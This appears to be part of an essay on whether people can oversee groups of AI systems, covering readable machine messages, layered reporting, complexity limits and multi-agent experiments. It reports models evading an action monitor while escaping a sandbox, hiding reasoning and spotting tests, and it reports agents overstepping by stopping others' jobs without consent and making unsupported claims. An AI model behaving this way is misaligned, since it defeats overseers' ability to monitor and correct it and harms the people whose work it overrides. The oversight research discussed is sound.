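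Norms could help overseers predict what a group of AI systems will do. Consider two programs that draw power for their districts from one line, which can carry 100 megawatts, and neither can see the other's demand. If both obey a norm that limits each to 50 megawatts, the line can't overload, whatever the programs observe or intend. An engineer can predict this without understanding either program. But the norm can waste capacity. If one district needs 70 megawatts and the other 20, the first goes short by 20 although the line has room. The programs could avoid the waste by telling each other how much they need, but then the line's safety would depend on whether their messages were true.

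Critch and Krueger hope for theorems about whether a group of AI systems is likely to become prepotent or dangerous. None of the experiments they surveyed in 2020 had a rigorous theory of how coordination ought to work. The basic Dec-POMDP assumes a shared goal, so it doesn't describe the systems of rival companies. Critch and Krueger add that coordination methods may be safer if a human can join the group as a member, which the methods of the time did little to allow.

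### Messages that people can read

The fourteenth direction is to make communication between machines readable. Critch and Krueger compare it to rules that require companies to keep auditable correspondence, which make corruption harder but don't prevent it. They suggest, for example, that a person occasionally inspect a message between machines and impose a heavy penalty if it makes no sense.

The penalty must be heavy if inspections are rare. If a private shorthand saves the machines effort on each message and a person reads one message in 1,000, the penalty must exceed 1,000 times the saving per message. The method also fails if a message looks ordinary but has a hidden second meaning. Critch and Krueger mention steganography, the hiding of information in plain sight, in image-generating networks called CycleGANs. One learned to hide details of an aerial photograph inside a street map.

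Language models have made this problem easier for now because they can write to one another in ordinary language. *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report for UK AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines whether such advantages will last. Taylor's LessWrong summary of the report lists communication in text among the properties that support oversight today but may disappear.

Text is a slow way for AI systems to communicate. Llama 3 70B picks each piece of text from about 128,000 possibilities, so a piece carries at most 17 bits of information. The model computes that choice from a list of 8,192 numbers, which take up about 131,000 bits at the usual precision, or 7,700 times as much. Researchers call it latent communication when systems send each other such numbers directly. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, puts their information density at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of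 text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that some groups of agents already exchange stored internal results instead of text, and that a third party can no longer read what they send.

If systems exchange enough of this material, they may no longer count as several, because operational separation requires that relatively little information flow between them. Overseers would then have a single system whose internal messages they can't read.

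*Beyond tokens* describes a compromise in which agents use ordinary language for final answers and justifications, and latent messages for the steps in between. This helps a user who wants to check an answer, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to understand how the agents relate to one another. For example, the overstated forecasts on the city's grid occur in messages between two programs and might never appear in a final answer.

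*Verifiable Semantics* instead has agents describe the same events and certifies a term only if their uses of it rarely disagree. The agents then reason only with certified terms, and repeated tests show when a term's meaning has drifted. The method reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% among fine-tuned language models. But agents can agree on a term that people misunderstand, as they might with "fudge". Overseers would have to take the same tests to find out whether they understand a term as the agents do.

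### Layered reporting

Readable messages don't help much if there are too many to read. Critch and Krueger's sixteenth direction is based on how large companies handle this problem. A chief executive can't follow thousands of employees, so she reads summaries from a few managers, asks for details when she wants them and decides the questions they refer to her. Each manager does the same one level down. AI systems could do the work of middle managers, and people could read reports at several levels as well as at the top.

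Suppose one overseer reads reports from ten AI managers. Each manager reads reports from ten lower managers, and each lower manager reads reports from ten working agents. The overseer then covers 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 working agents by reading only ten reports.

A warning from one of those agents has to be passed to the lower manager, then to the upper manager, and then to the overseer. If each of these three handoffs passes on 90% of warnings, only about 73% reach the overseer (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), even though every manager is fairly reliable. For 99% to arrive, each handoff would have to pass on about 99.7%. A flatter structure also loses fewer warnings. If the overseer and each manager read 32 reports, two handoffs are enough to cover 1,024 agents and 81% of warnings arrive, but the overseer has more than three times as much to read.

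This calculation treats the losses as independent. If they are, an agent that sends the same warning three times has a 98% chance of getting at least one through. But if all the managers are copies of one model, they may dismiss the same kinds of warning at every level, and then repeating the warning won't help.

The overseer can bypass the managers by reading the raw records of randomly chosen agents. If 5% of the agents have a fault that their records reveal, an overseer who checks ten agents a day has a 40% chance of picking at least one faulty agent on the first day and a 92% chance over five days. Random checks are much less likely to find a single faulty agent among 1,000.

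A hierarchy is also better at passing on news about individual agents than at revealing relationships between them. For any working agent, 900 of the other 999 report through a different upper manager, so only the overseer receives news of both that agent and any of those 900. Everyone can miss a change in the group's total behaviour. Suppose managers report an increase in an agent's power use only if it exceeds 5%, and all 1,000 agents increase theirs by 4%. Nobody sends a warning, but a grid with 3% to spare is overloaded. Overseers can catch this by measuring total demand directly.

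Critch and Krueger also find it unclear how to ensure that the reports reflect reality and aren't just "rationalizations". They add that an institution may employ too few people to read the reports, either to work faster or to avoid accountability. And people who privately fear an unprecedented catastrophe may be uncomfortable reporting it, so the hierarchy could fail because of its human members.

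### Lessons from human organisations

Tomašev and colleagues draw on research about how people delegate to one another, including the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For a person overseeing AI agents, it is the number of agents they can watch without too much fatigue or too many errors. The right number depends on the task, so the ten reports in the example might be too many for a nuclear plant and too few for a warehouse.

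False alarms reduce the number of agents one overseer can supervise. If each of 1,000 agents raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred, there will be about ten false alarms a day. If a genuine warning comes once a month, there will be about 300 false alarms for each genuine one. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests will start approving them by habit. The researchers propose letting routine work proceed without interruption and requiring a justification or manual intervention when uncertainty is high.

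They also borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation, where it means a difference in rank or experience large enough to impede communication. A junior pilot may not contradict a captain who is making a mistake. Similarly, an AI agent that tends to please may not challenge an order from a person or a more capable agent. Layered reporting would then lose warnings before the first handoff. If working agents raise only 80% of the warnings they should, just 58% reach the overseer.

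A *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions that someone follows without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues write that for current AI systems, this zone includes nearly anything that the systems' safety training and standing instructions don't forbid. Agents in a long chain can therefore pass on small misunderstandings without questioning them. Suppose a city asks one agent to keep complaints low during a heat wave. That agent tells a second to spare the districts that complain most, and the second tells a third to cut off the districts that make the fewest calls. The third agent cuts off a neighbourhood of elderly people who rarely use the phone. None of the three instructions looks dangerous by itself. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and either challenge them or ask a person.

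Their last proposal is to delegate only *verifiable tasks*. Before handing over a task, the delegator decides how to check the result. If that would be too subjective, expensive or complicated, the delegator divides the task into smaller ones until a test or a formal proof can check each piece. When agents delegate in a chain, the second agent checks the third agent's work and signs a statement about it. The first agent then checks that statement and the second agent's own work.

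Such signatures help with tracing because they show who vouched for what, but they don't make a careless check any better. Checking the pieces also doesn't guarantee that they work together. The forecasting and switching programs could each pass their own tests while working together less and less well. Some tasks are also hard to divide. Engineers can test whether a program cut power to the districts it was told to, but not which districts most deserve power.

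### Is one system easier to read than several?

Two papers from 2026 suggest that even a single AI system is becoming harder to understand. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, and concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that will probably erode unless developers act. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

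One such property is that models have needed to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reported the institute's measurements. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

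Watching actions alone is a weak substitute. In another of the institute's tests, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one without its safeguards. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

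Pre-release tests are also becoming harder to interpret. According to UK AISI, the most advanced models are getting better at spotting a test and changing how they act during it. When they do, the results are a poor guide to what they will do later. The drills that overseers would use to check their predictions about a group have the same problem.

Researchers can try to read a model's internal computations directly. Taylor reports that developers have started using simple detectors for this in some products, but more advanced methods aren't yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them. Models' written reasoning therefore remains valuable while overseers can still read it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, finds that a weaker model monitors a stronger one better if it can read the stronger one's reasoning, and that asking follow-up questions also helps.

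A group of AI systems can be as hard to understand as a single system, because every member can have the same problems. But dividing the work gives overseers more to inspect. For example, a separate forecasting program has to output its forecasts, and an engineer can read and check them if they are in text, although they could be misleading.

A single system is easier to trace, because one log can hold everything it did. A developer could combine this advantage with that of several systems by having them communicate only in text and recording every message in one place. The systems would be slower, because text carries far less information than latent communication.

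Whether anyone can insist on such an arrangement depends on who runs the systems. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations. An organisation that governs every agent can impose rules on the whole group. Organisations that share an environment have to agree on the rules. The open internet has no central authority, and an overseer there may be able to read only one side of a conversation.

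## When does a group of AI systems become too complex to oversee?

The number of relationships among AI systems grows much faster than the number of systems, so whether overseers can follow those relationships depends partly on how many systems there are.

### Counting relationships

A group of *n* systems contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each system can pair with *n* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Increasing a group from 4 systems to 40 makes it 10 times as large but gives it 130 times as many pairs (780 instead of 6).

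Checking pairs can miss problems that only larger groups cause. Suppose three programs each draw 40 megawatts from a power line that can carry 100. An engineer who runs them two at a time never sees more than 80 megawatts, but all three together overload the line. To be certain of catching every such problem, overseers would have to consider every group of two or more systems. With *n* systems, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 such groups. Each system is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, but the empty group and the *n* groups with one member don't count. Four systems form 11 groups and 40 form about 1.1 trillion, with each new system more than doubling the number.

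People who manage other people face the same growth. V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant, counted a manager's relationships in a 1933 paper, reprinted in Gulick and Urwick's *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937). In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each man alone, which makes two relationships. Dick's view of Harry and Harry's view of Dick make two more, since Tom has to allow for both when the men work together without him. Dick also behaves differently when Harry is present, and Harry when Dick is, which brings Tom's total to six.

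A manager with *n* subordinates has *n* relationships with individual subordinates. There are also *n*(*n* − 1) relationships based on one subordinate's opinion of another, and *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) based on the manager dealing with a subordinate while colleagues are present. The total is *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1), or 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 222 for six. Hiring a fifth subordinate therefore increases the number of relationships by 127% but the number of subordinates by only 25%.

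Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five direct subordinates, and probably four, unless their work is routine. But he reached this limit by assuming that a manager can watch 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 involving groups, which are the numbers that four subordinates produce. The limit itself comes from the experience of generals and executives, and his formula only explains why there might be one. He also gave every relationship the same weight because he saw no way to compare them.

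### How many systems can a team handle?

Suppose a team of overseers can examine 500 relationships properly. The number of AI systems it can handle depends on which relationships matter:

| What the team must examine | Limit with 500 relationships | Limit with 1,000 relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Each system's link to a central hub | 500 systems | 1,000 systems |
| Every pair | 32 systems (496 pairs) | 45 systems (990 pairs) |
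| Every group of two or more | 8 systems (247 groups) | 9 systems (502 groups) |
| Everything in Graicunas's count | 7 systems (490 relationships) | 7 systems (490 relationships) |

If the systems deal only with a hub, a city that doubles its oversight staff can run twice as many systems. If the staff must examine every group of systems, doubling their number lets the city add only one system, or none by Graicunas's count. With 32 systems, they would have 4.3 billion groups to examine.

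These formulas count possible relationships, many of which may not exist or matter. In the overloaded line example, the three programs form four groups, but an engineer can protect the line by measuring only the total current. Identical copies also make oversight simpler. If 32 copies of a program do the same job in the same way, any two groups of the same size behave alike, so overseers need to examine only 31 kinds of group. But copies with different tasks and memories are not interchangeable, and overseers can't always find a single number that reveals the danger. The table is best read as a range that contains the real workload.

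### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Even a single relationship can cause trouble. In 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) explains the prices.

Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used programs to set their prices for the same book. Once a day, profnath's program changed its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook's program changed its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they rose roughly 27% a day. At that rate, a $135 book reaches $23.7 million in 51 days. The price peaked on 18 April, and the next day profnath's fell to $106.23, presumably because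 someone had noticed.

Both rules make commercial sense. The seller profnath apparently wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy it from the other seller if an order came in, so it had to charge more. Against a competitor with a fixed price of $50, profnath's program would have set a price of $49.92 and bordeebook's a price of $63.53. The prices kept rising because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. If bordeebook had added less than 0.17% to its rival's price, both prices would have drifted down. Nobody could have discovered this by studying only one of the programs.

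This group was easy to understand for anyone who looked. Eisen worked out both pricing rules within days from public prices, without seeing any code. He noted that things could get stranger and harder to work out with more than two sellers.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved many more programs and much more money. Critch and Krueger cite it as a warning. They add that if AI lets algorithms act and interact more broadly, unexpected effects could be much larger and hard to anticipate in detail.

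*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes two American regulators' account of the crash. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of these contracts and then began reselling them to one another.

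These high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Such trading makes a market look busy when it has few real buyers. Under the selling program's rule, those 27,000 contracts alone would have called for another 2,430 sales, about 12 times the number of contracts the traders had added to their holdings.

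By 2:45:28, offers to buy the contract had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. But the disruption had already spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

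Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. An overseer waiting for one of their programs to behave oddly would have had no warning. Yet an earlier version of the paper, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that these traders' responses made the crash worse, though they did not trigger it. A measurement of the whole market would have been more useful. Over the four days studied, the combined net holdings of all the firms that bought and resold within the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of a 75,000-contract sale.

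These parts arguably weren't safe. A pricing program with no maximum and a selling program that ignores the price are both badly designed, and a careful inspector might have rejected them. One remedy is to put a price limit in one program, which works even if its owner knows nothing about the others. But the inspector has to know which limit to ask for. This is easy for a book, whose price should never reach a million dollars, and much harder for an AI system that can act in ways its developers haven't imagined.

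Critch and Krueger describe a case in which one group deploys a powerful AI system that manages machine learning projects online. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks a key ability. At about the same time, another group publishes an algorithm. The system learns of the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes prepotent. People could have stopped either release on its own, but to foresee the outcome, an inspector of the first system would have had to anticipate everything that anyone else might publish.

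### The mathematics of planning for a group

Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to plan for a group of systems, a different task from overseeing one. They use the Dec-POMDP, the model in which each system sees only part of the world and all of them share one reward. The question is whether any plan can earn at least a given average reward within a fixed number of steps, known as a finite horizon. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), the online edition of a paper whose journal version appeared in 2002, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman compare three cases:

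- *One system with full information.* This problem is P-complete. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, doubling the size might quadruple the time. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class.
- *One system with partial information.* This problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve problems in PSPACE with a reasonable amount of memory, but the time may grow exponentially, so that each small addition to the problem doubles it.
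- *Two or more cooperating systems with partial information.* This problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and just writing down a solution can take that long. Finding one will probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

For a problem of size 10, exponential time might mean 2¹⁰ steps, or 1,024, while doubly exponential time might mean 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can solve every NEXP-complete problem within the time that P allows. This limit applies to AI planners too, however capable they are.

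Partial information is much harder to handle with two systems than with one. A single system can work out what to do after one series of observations without deciding what it would have done after another. When there are two systems and neither has access to the other's observations, each choice has to fit everything the other might be doing, so a planner has to settle both complete plans together.

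Bernstein and colleagues prove their result with a tiling puzzle. A square floor is about a million tiles wide, and only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Two positions on the floor are chosen by coin flips. Each of two systems learns one position, but not the other, and must name a tile for it. They lose if the positions are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, or if the corner position doesn't get the particular tile it requires. They can be sure of never losing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire floor, which has about a trillion positions. Yet the game lasts only about 80 steps, one for each coin flip.

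The complexity class is the same for two such systems as for a hundred, so by this measure the large increase in difficulty comes with the second system. This seems to favour relying on one system, although the problem becomes P-complete again if the systems can share everything at no cost, so that each knows the full state of the world (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*). Systems that did this constantly would probably count as one, because the test of operational separation requires relatively little information to flow between them. When messages have a cost, they can still improve the group's results, but the worst case is as hard as it is without them.

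These theorems are of little use for judging how hard oversight is. They concern the worst cases, and a city's grid may be nothing like the tiling puzzle. They also concern the best possible plan, while most people would be content with a good one. (Goldman and Zilberstein note that finding a plan provably close to the best is just as hard in the worst case.) Most importantly, the theorems are about finding a plan, whereas overseers have to judge whether the systems they already have will stay within safe limits.

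Predicting what a group of AI systems will do may be much easier if each program follows a short, fixed rule, because an engineer can run all of them in a simulation and see what happens. Rare disasters are harder to find this way, since an engineer needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million. In other respects, people overseeing several companies' AI systems are worse off than the planners in the theorems, who know exactly how the world responds to each action and whose systems all have the same goal.

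### How structure reduces the work

Large groups are not always hard to follow, and the economist Herbert Simon explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He defined a complex system roughly as "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way" (quoted in *Complex systems*, 2011). He observed that many such systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts interact strongly within clusters and weakly between them. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The clusters behave almost independently in the short run and affect one another in the long run only through their aggregate behaviour, so overseers can ignore most of the details inside them.

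Overseers have far fewer groups to examine when systems work in clusters that interact only in limited ways. Suppose 32 systems are divided into eight clusters of four, and each cluster affects the others only through one total, such as its demand for power. Each cluster contains 11 groups of two or more systems, for a total of 88, and the clusters themselves form another 247 groups. A team that can examine 500 groups could easily cover all 335. Without clusters, the same 32 systems form 4.3 billion groups.

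The lecture notes *Chapter 8* summarise Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who must try whole combinations needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts on average. To check a group of AI systems one cluster at a time, overseers need a similar signal that reliably shows a cluster works properly whatever the others do.

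Structure can also make planning easier. Goldman and Zilberstein consider two robots trying to meet on another planet. If neither robot's movements affect what the other can do or see, and their combined observations reveal the whole situation, the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. A computer can then check a proposed plan quickly, although finding one may still be slow. If there is also only one possible meeting place and every move is penalized equally, each robot can plan its own best route, and the problem is P-complete. These simplifications no longer apply if both robots can push the same boulder, because one robot's movements can then affect what the other can do.

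Human organisations have long relied on sparse links. Graicunas pointed out that a British general in the First World War could supervise six subordinates because three of them commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. *V.A. Graicunas and the Span of Control* (1974) makes a similar exception for repetitive work that managers control through each worker's output. If each AI system is linked to only four others, a team that can examine 500 links can cover 250 systems, nearly eight times as many as if every pair were linked. Effects can still pass along a chain of links, however.

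A protocol, a fixed set of rules for every interaction, can reduce the work further. Critch and Krueger cite the internet's protocols as an example for optimists, because a community with no formal hierarchy created and maintains them. Engineers can check each computer against the protocol, which takes *n* checks instead of *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The exchange's five-second pause during the flash crash worked similarly because it applied to every trader, regardless of how their programs interacted. But the internet's protocols govern how data travels and put almost no limit on what it is used for. Overseers of powerful AI systems would need rules about the effects of messages as well as their form, and rules about effects are much harder to write.

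Clusters and protocols can therefore keep a large group simple enough to oversee, but only if the structure is real and lasts. Clusters that run copies of the same model share its flaws, even if they never exchange a message. Links that are usually weak can also become strong in a crisis. In May 2010, for example, traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the selling from futures to shares within minutes. Capable AI systems might open channels that their designers didn't plan if that helped them finish their work. Rival developers would also have to agree on the structure, although each might gain by exempting itself.

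### Signs that a group has passed the limit

The limit depends on the group's structure and its overseers' skill, so nobody can calculate it from the number of systems alone. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a "cognitive complexity wall", the point at which a system's dependencies exceed what a team can keep in mind. Whether a team reaches this point depends on how concentrated, deep and unstable those dependencies are. Overseers can look for evidence that they have reached it.

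One sign that a group has become too complex to oversee is that people can predict its members' behavior more reliably than the group's. If engineers' 90%-confident forecasts come true 90% of the time for the individual programs running a power grid but only 60% of the time for the whole grid, the engineers understand the programs but not how they interact. A related sign is that every program reports normal operation while some measure of the whole grid, such as total demand, is far outside its usual range.

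Investigations may also fall behind. The flash crash lasted 36 minutes, but regulators published their findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). A team that takes five months to explain each serious incident, and faces a new one every month, will have about ten unexplained incidents after a year. Even without incidents, the overseers' knowledge can go out of date. If a team re-examines 20 pairs a week, it needs 25 weeks to cover the 496 pairs among 32 systems. If a typical relationship changes every ten weeks, most of what the team knows will be wrong by then.

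Overseers may respond to growing complexity by checking less. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites early studies of software and web agents, which suggest that people already oversee these agents selectively because their behaviour is too fast and complex to inspect as it happens. Selective checking can work well if overseers choose cases at random and know how many problems they are likely to miss, but it is a sign of trouble if they read whatever is easiest and approve the rest.

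Overseers can also watch how bad news reaches them. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends the management theorist Stafford Beer's idea of a channel that carries severe warnings past every layer of managers to the person in charge. This channel should rarely be the first source of news. If engineers learn of most serious problems through it, or from angry customers, they can no longer tell from the regular reports what the group is doing.

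One remedy is to add AI systems that supervise the others. *The CASE Framework* cites practitioners who find that human review fails at the speed and scale of AI agents, and who propose that machines handle the details while people set the boundaries. This may help, but the supervisors also become part of the group. Adding one to a group of eight raises the number of possible combinations of two or more systems from 247 to 502, though the group's structure may keep most of these from mattering. If each new supervisor soon seems to need its own supervisor, the group is probably growing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

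Perhaps the plainest test is to predict what would happen if one system were switched off, and then switch it off in a drill. Operators who don't dare to run the drill because they can't tell what else would fail have already lost some control. With ordinary systems, people can wait for signs like these and then remove some of the systems or the links between them, but with near-prepotent systems the first clear sign might come too late. Overseers would therefore have to look for it in isolated trials, adding one system at a time and stopping when their predictions begin to fail.

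## What have groups of AI agents done so far?

Today's AI agents are weak enough that researchers can run groups of them, let them fail and study the results. Most of this work measures how well a group does its job, and very little measures legibility, or how well people can follow what the group is doing. A group could keep a city's lights on for years in ways that no engineer can explain, or cause a blackout for a reason that is obvious from its logs. The argument for building at most one very powerful system is about legibility, so evidence that groups perform badly supports it only indirectly.

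### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, offers the most direct comparison. It simulates people who want different things from a shared resource. In one arrangement, a single agent called the coordinator receives everyone's requests. In the others, each person has a separate agent, with or without a way to message the other agents. In Critch and Krueger's labels, the coordinator is a multi/single arrangement and the teams of separate agents are multi/multi.

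The study has four simulated environments:

- *A computing budget.* Between 4 and 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight, but the jobs need more computing than the budget allows. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), and the budget is 100 million.
- *A merge queue.* Four programmers each want to add a correction to a shared codebase before a release, and there isn't enough time to test all four.
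- *A clinic.* Urgent patients call a clinic with no free appointments. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment and then rebook the patient who lost it. A team here has 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller.
- *Personal assistants.* Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a particular request, such as having only a side dish.

Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios and usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement. They tested up to five models in each environment: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max from Alibaba.

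In every environment, the coordinator did better overall than the team whose agents could send messages. The results for the two Claude models were:

| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, each patient gives all the facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
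| Clinic, the facts arrive over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible plan. The clinic rows give the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. Among the personal assistants, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. With the computing budget, a team of Opus 5 agents did roughly as well as a single Sonnet 5 coordinator, so the arrangement mattered about as much as the model.

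The gap varied a lot between models. When facts about the clinic's patients arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol scored 93% as a coordinator and 57% as a team, while Qwen3.8-max scored 76% and 68%. When each patient gave all the facts at once, GPT-5.6-sol's gap shrank to 4 points, which suggests that its agents mainly had trouble combining what each of them knew.

Being able to send messages did not always improve a team's results. It helped greatly with the computing budget, where teams without messages achieved only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the best result. But at the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). Agents there could also pass on information through shared notes about each patient.

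### Why the teams did worse

The main problem with the computing budget seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. Larger teams also had more agents that did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, so a team of 16 had only one or two active members on average. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. However, teams of different sizes faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

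Other agents overstepped by stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen teams did this an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 teams averaged 0.59 times, and Opus 5 teams never did it. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A city that judged its agents only by the group's score would therefore reward behaviour that many residents would object to.

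Missing information explains only some of the failures at the clinic. Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients in time after facts about them arrived over several calls. In 80% of these cases, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, and in 57%, the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. Those agents often booked the patient for a later day because that didn't require moving anyone else. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a substitute for an appointment, such as a place on a waiting list or advice on self-care.

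The personal assistants often committed to an order or booking before they had received the user's special request. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that made it. But the message had entered that agent's working context before it committed in only 47–67% of runs, depending on the model. Agents that had received the message in time honoured the request 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for those that hadn't.

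Agents often failed to follow the request even when they could see it. In 65–77% of team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing the item the person had asked for. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Paliskara and colleagues don't show that either behaviour caused the gap between teams and coordinators.

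### Rules and leaders

Most of these problems could be fixed, but the fix depended on the environment. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a leader beat teams without one at every size. When the researchers also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

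In the merge queue, the agents mostly needed to know the release manager's priorities. Without guidance, teams merged the more valuable of two corrections first only 19–49% of the time, compared with 97–100% for coordinators. Teams reached 97% of the best possible result once they knew the priorities and a leader had told them which correction to drop. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone.

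At the clinic, adding three instructions raised the success rate from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 teams and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5 teams. The instructions were not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment, to act on relevant facts even if they come from another caller, and to make the booking before the call ends. The coordinators scored lower, at 84% and 74%, but they were tested without these instructions, so the comparison favours the teams.

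Having a leader did not help the personal assistants. Researchers repeated runs in which Claude teams had failed, changing the setup in some of them. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47% of reruns when only a leader could place the order, compared with 46% when they tried again with no changes. They honoured it in 73% when the software refused to place an order until the agent had read all its messages. With the same block, Sonnet 5 teams honoured the request in 62% of reruns, compared with 30% with no changes.

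These fixes resemble the protocols that make large groups easier to oversee, because each one replaces many separate decisions with a rule. They suggest that much of a team's disadvantage comes from missing rules and can disappear when someone supplies them. But someone first had to diagnose the problem, and a rule that greatly helped one kind of team did little for another. Paliskara and colleagues also note that people can't assume there will be a leader in shared workspaces that nobody designed.

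The study can't show how often real agents fail like this, because the researchers designed every scenario so that people's requests would compete. They also used Claude models to judge whether an agent had consent and whether it had made something up, and didn't compare those judgements with human ones. The main scores are more reliable because they come directly from the software's logs. Other researchers may be slow to repeat the work, because running all 74 scenarios in MAMUBench, the study's benchmark, once with an Opus 5 team means processing about 3.4 billion tokens.

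### Working towards a shared goal

Agents that share a goal avoid some of these difficulties, particularly if they can work independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

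With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens (27 million compared with 6.5 million), but still found more flaws per million tokens, roughly ten compared with three. However, about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code where the independent agents had to look, and within that code the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's clearest advantage was that it could decide where to search. Its members built their own tools and specialised in different types of flaw.

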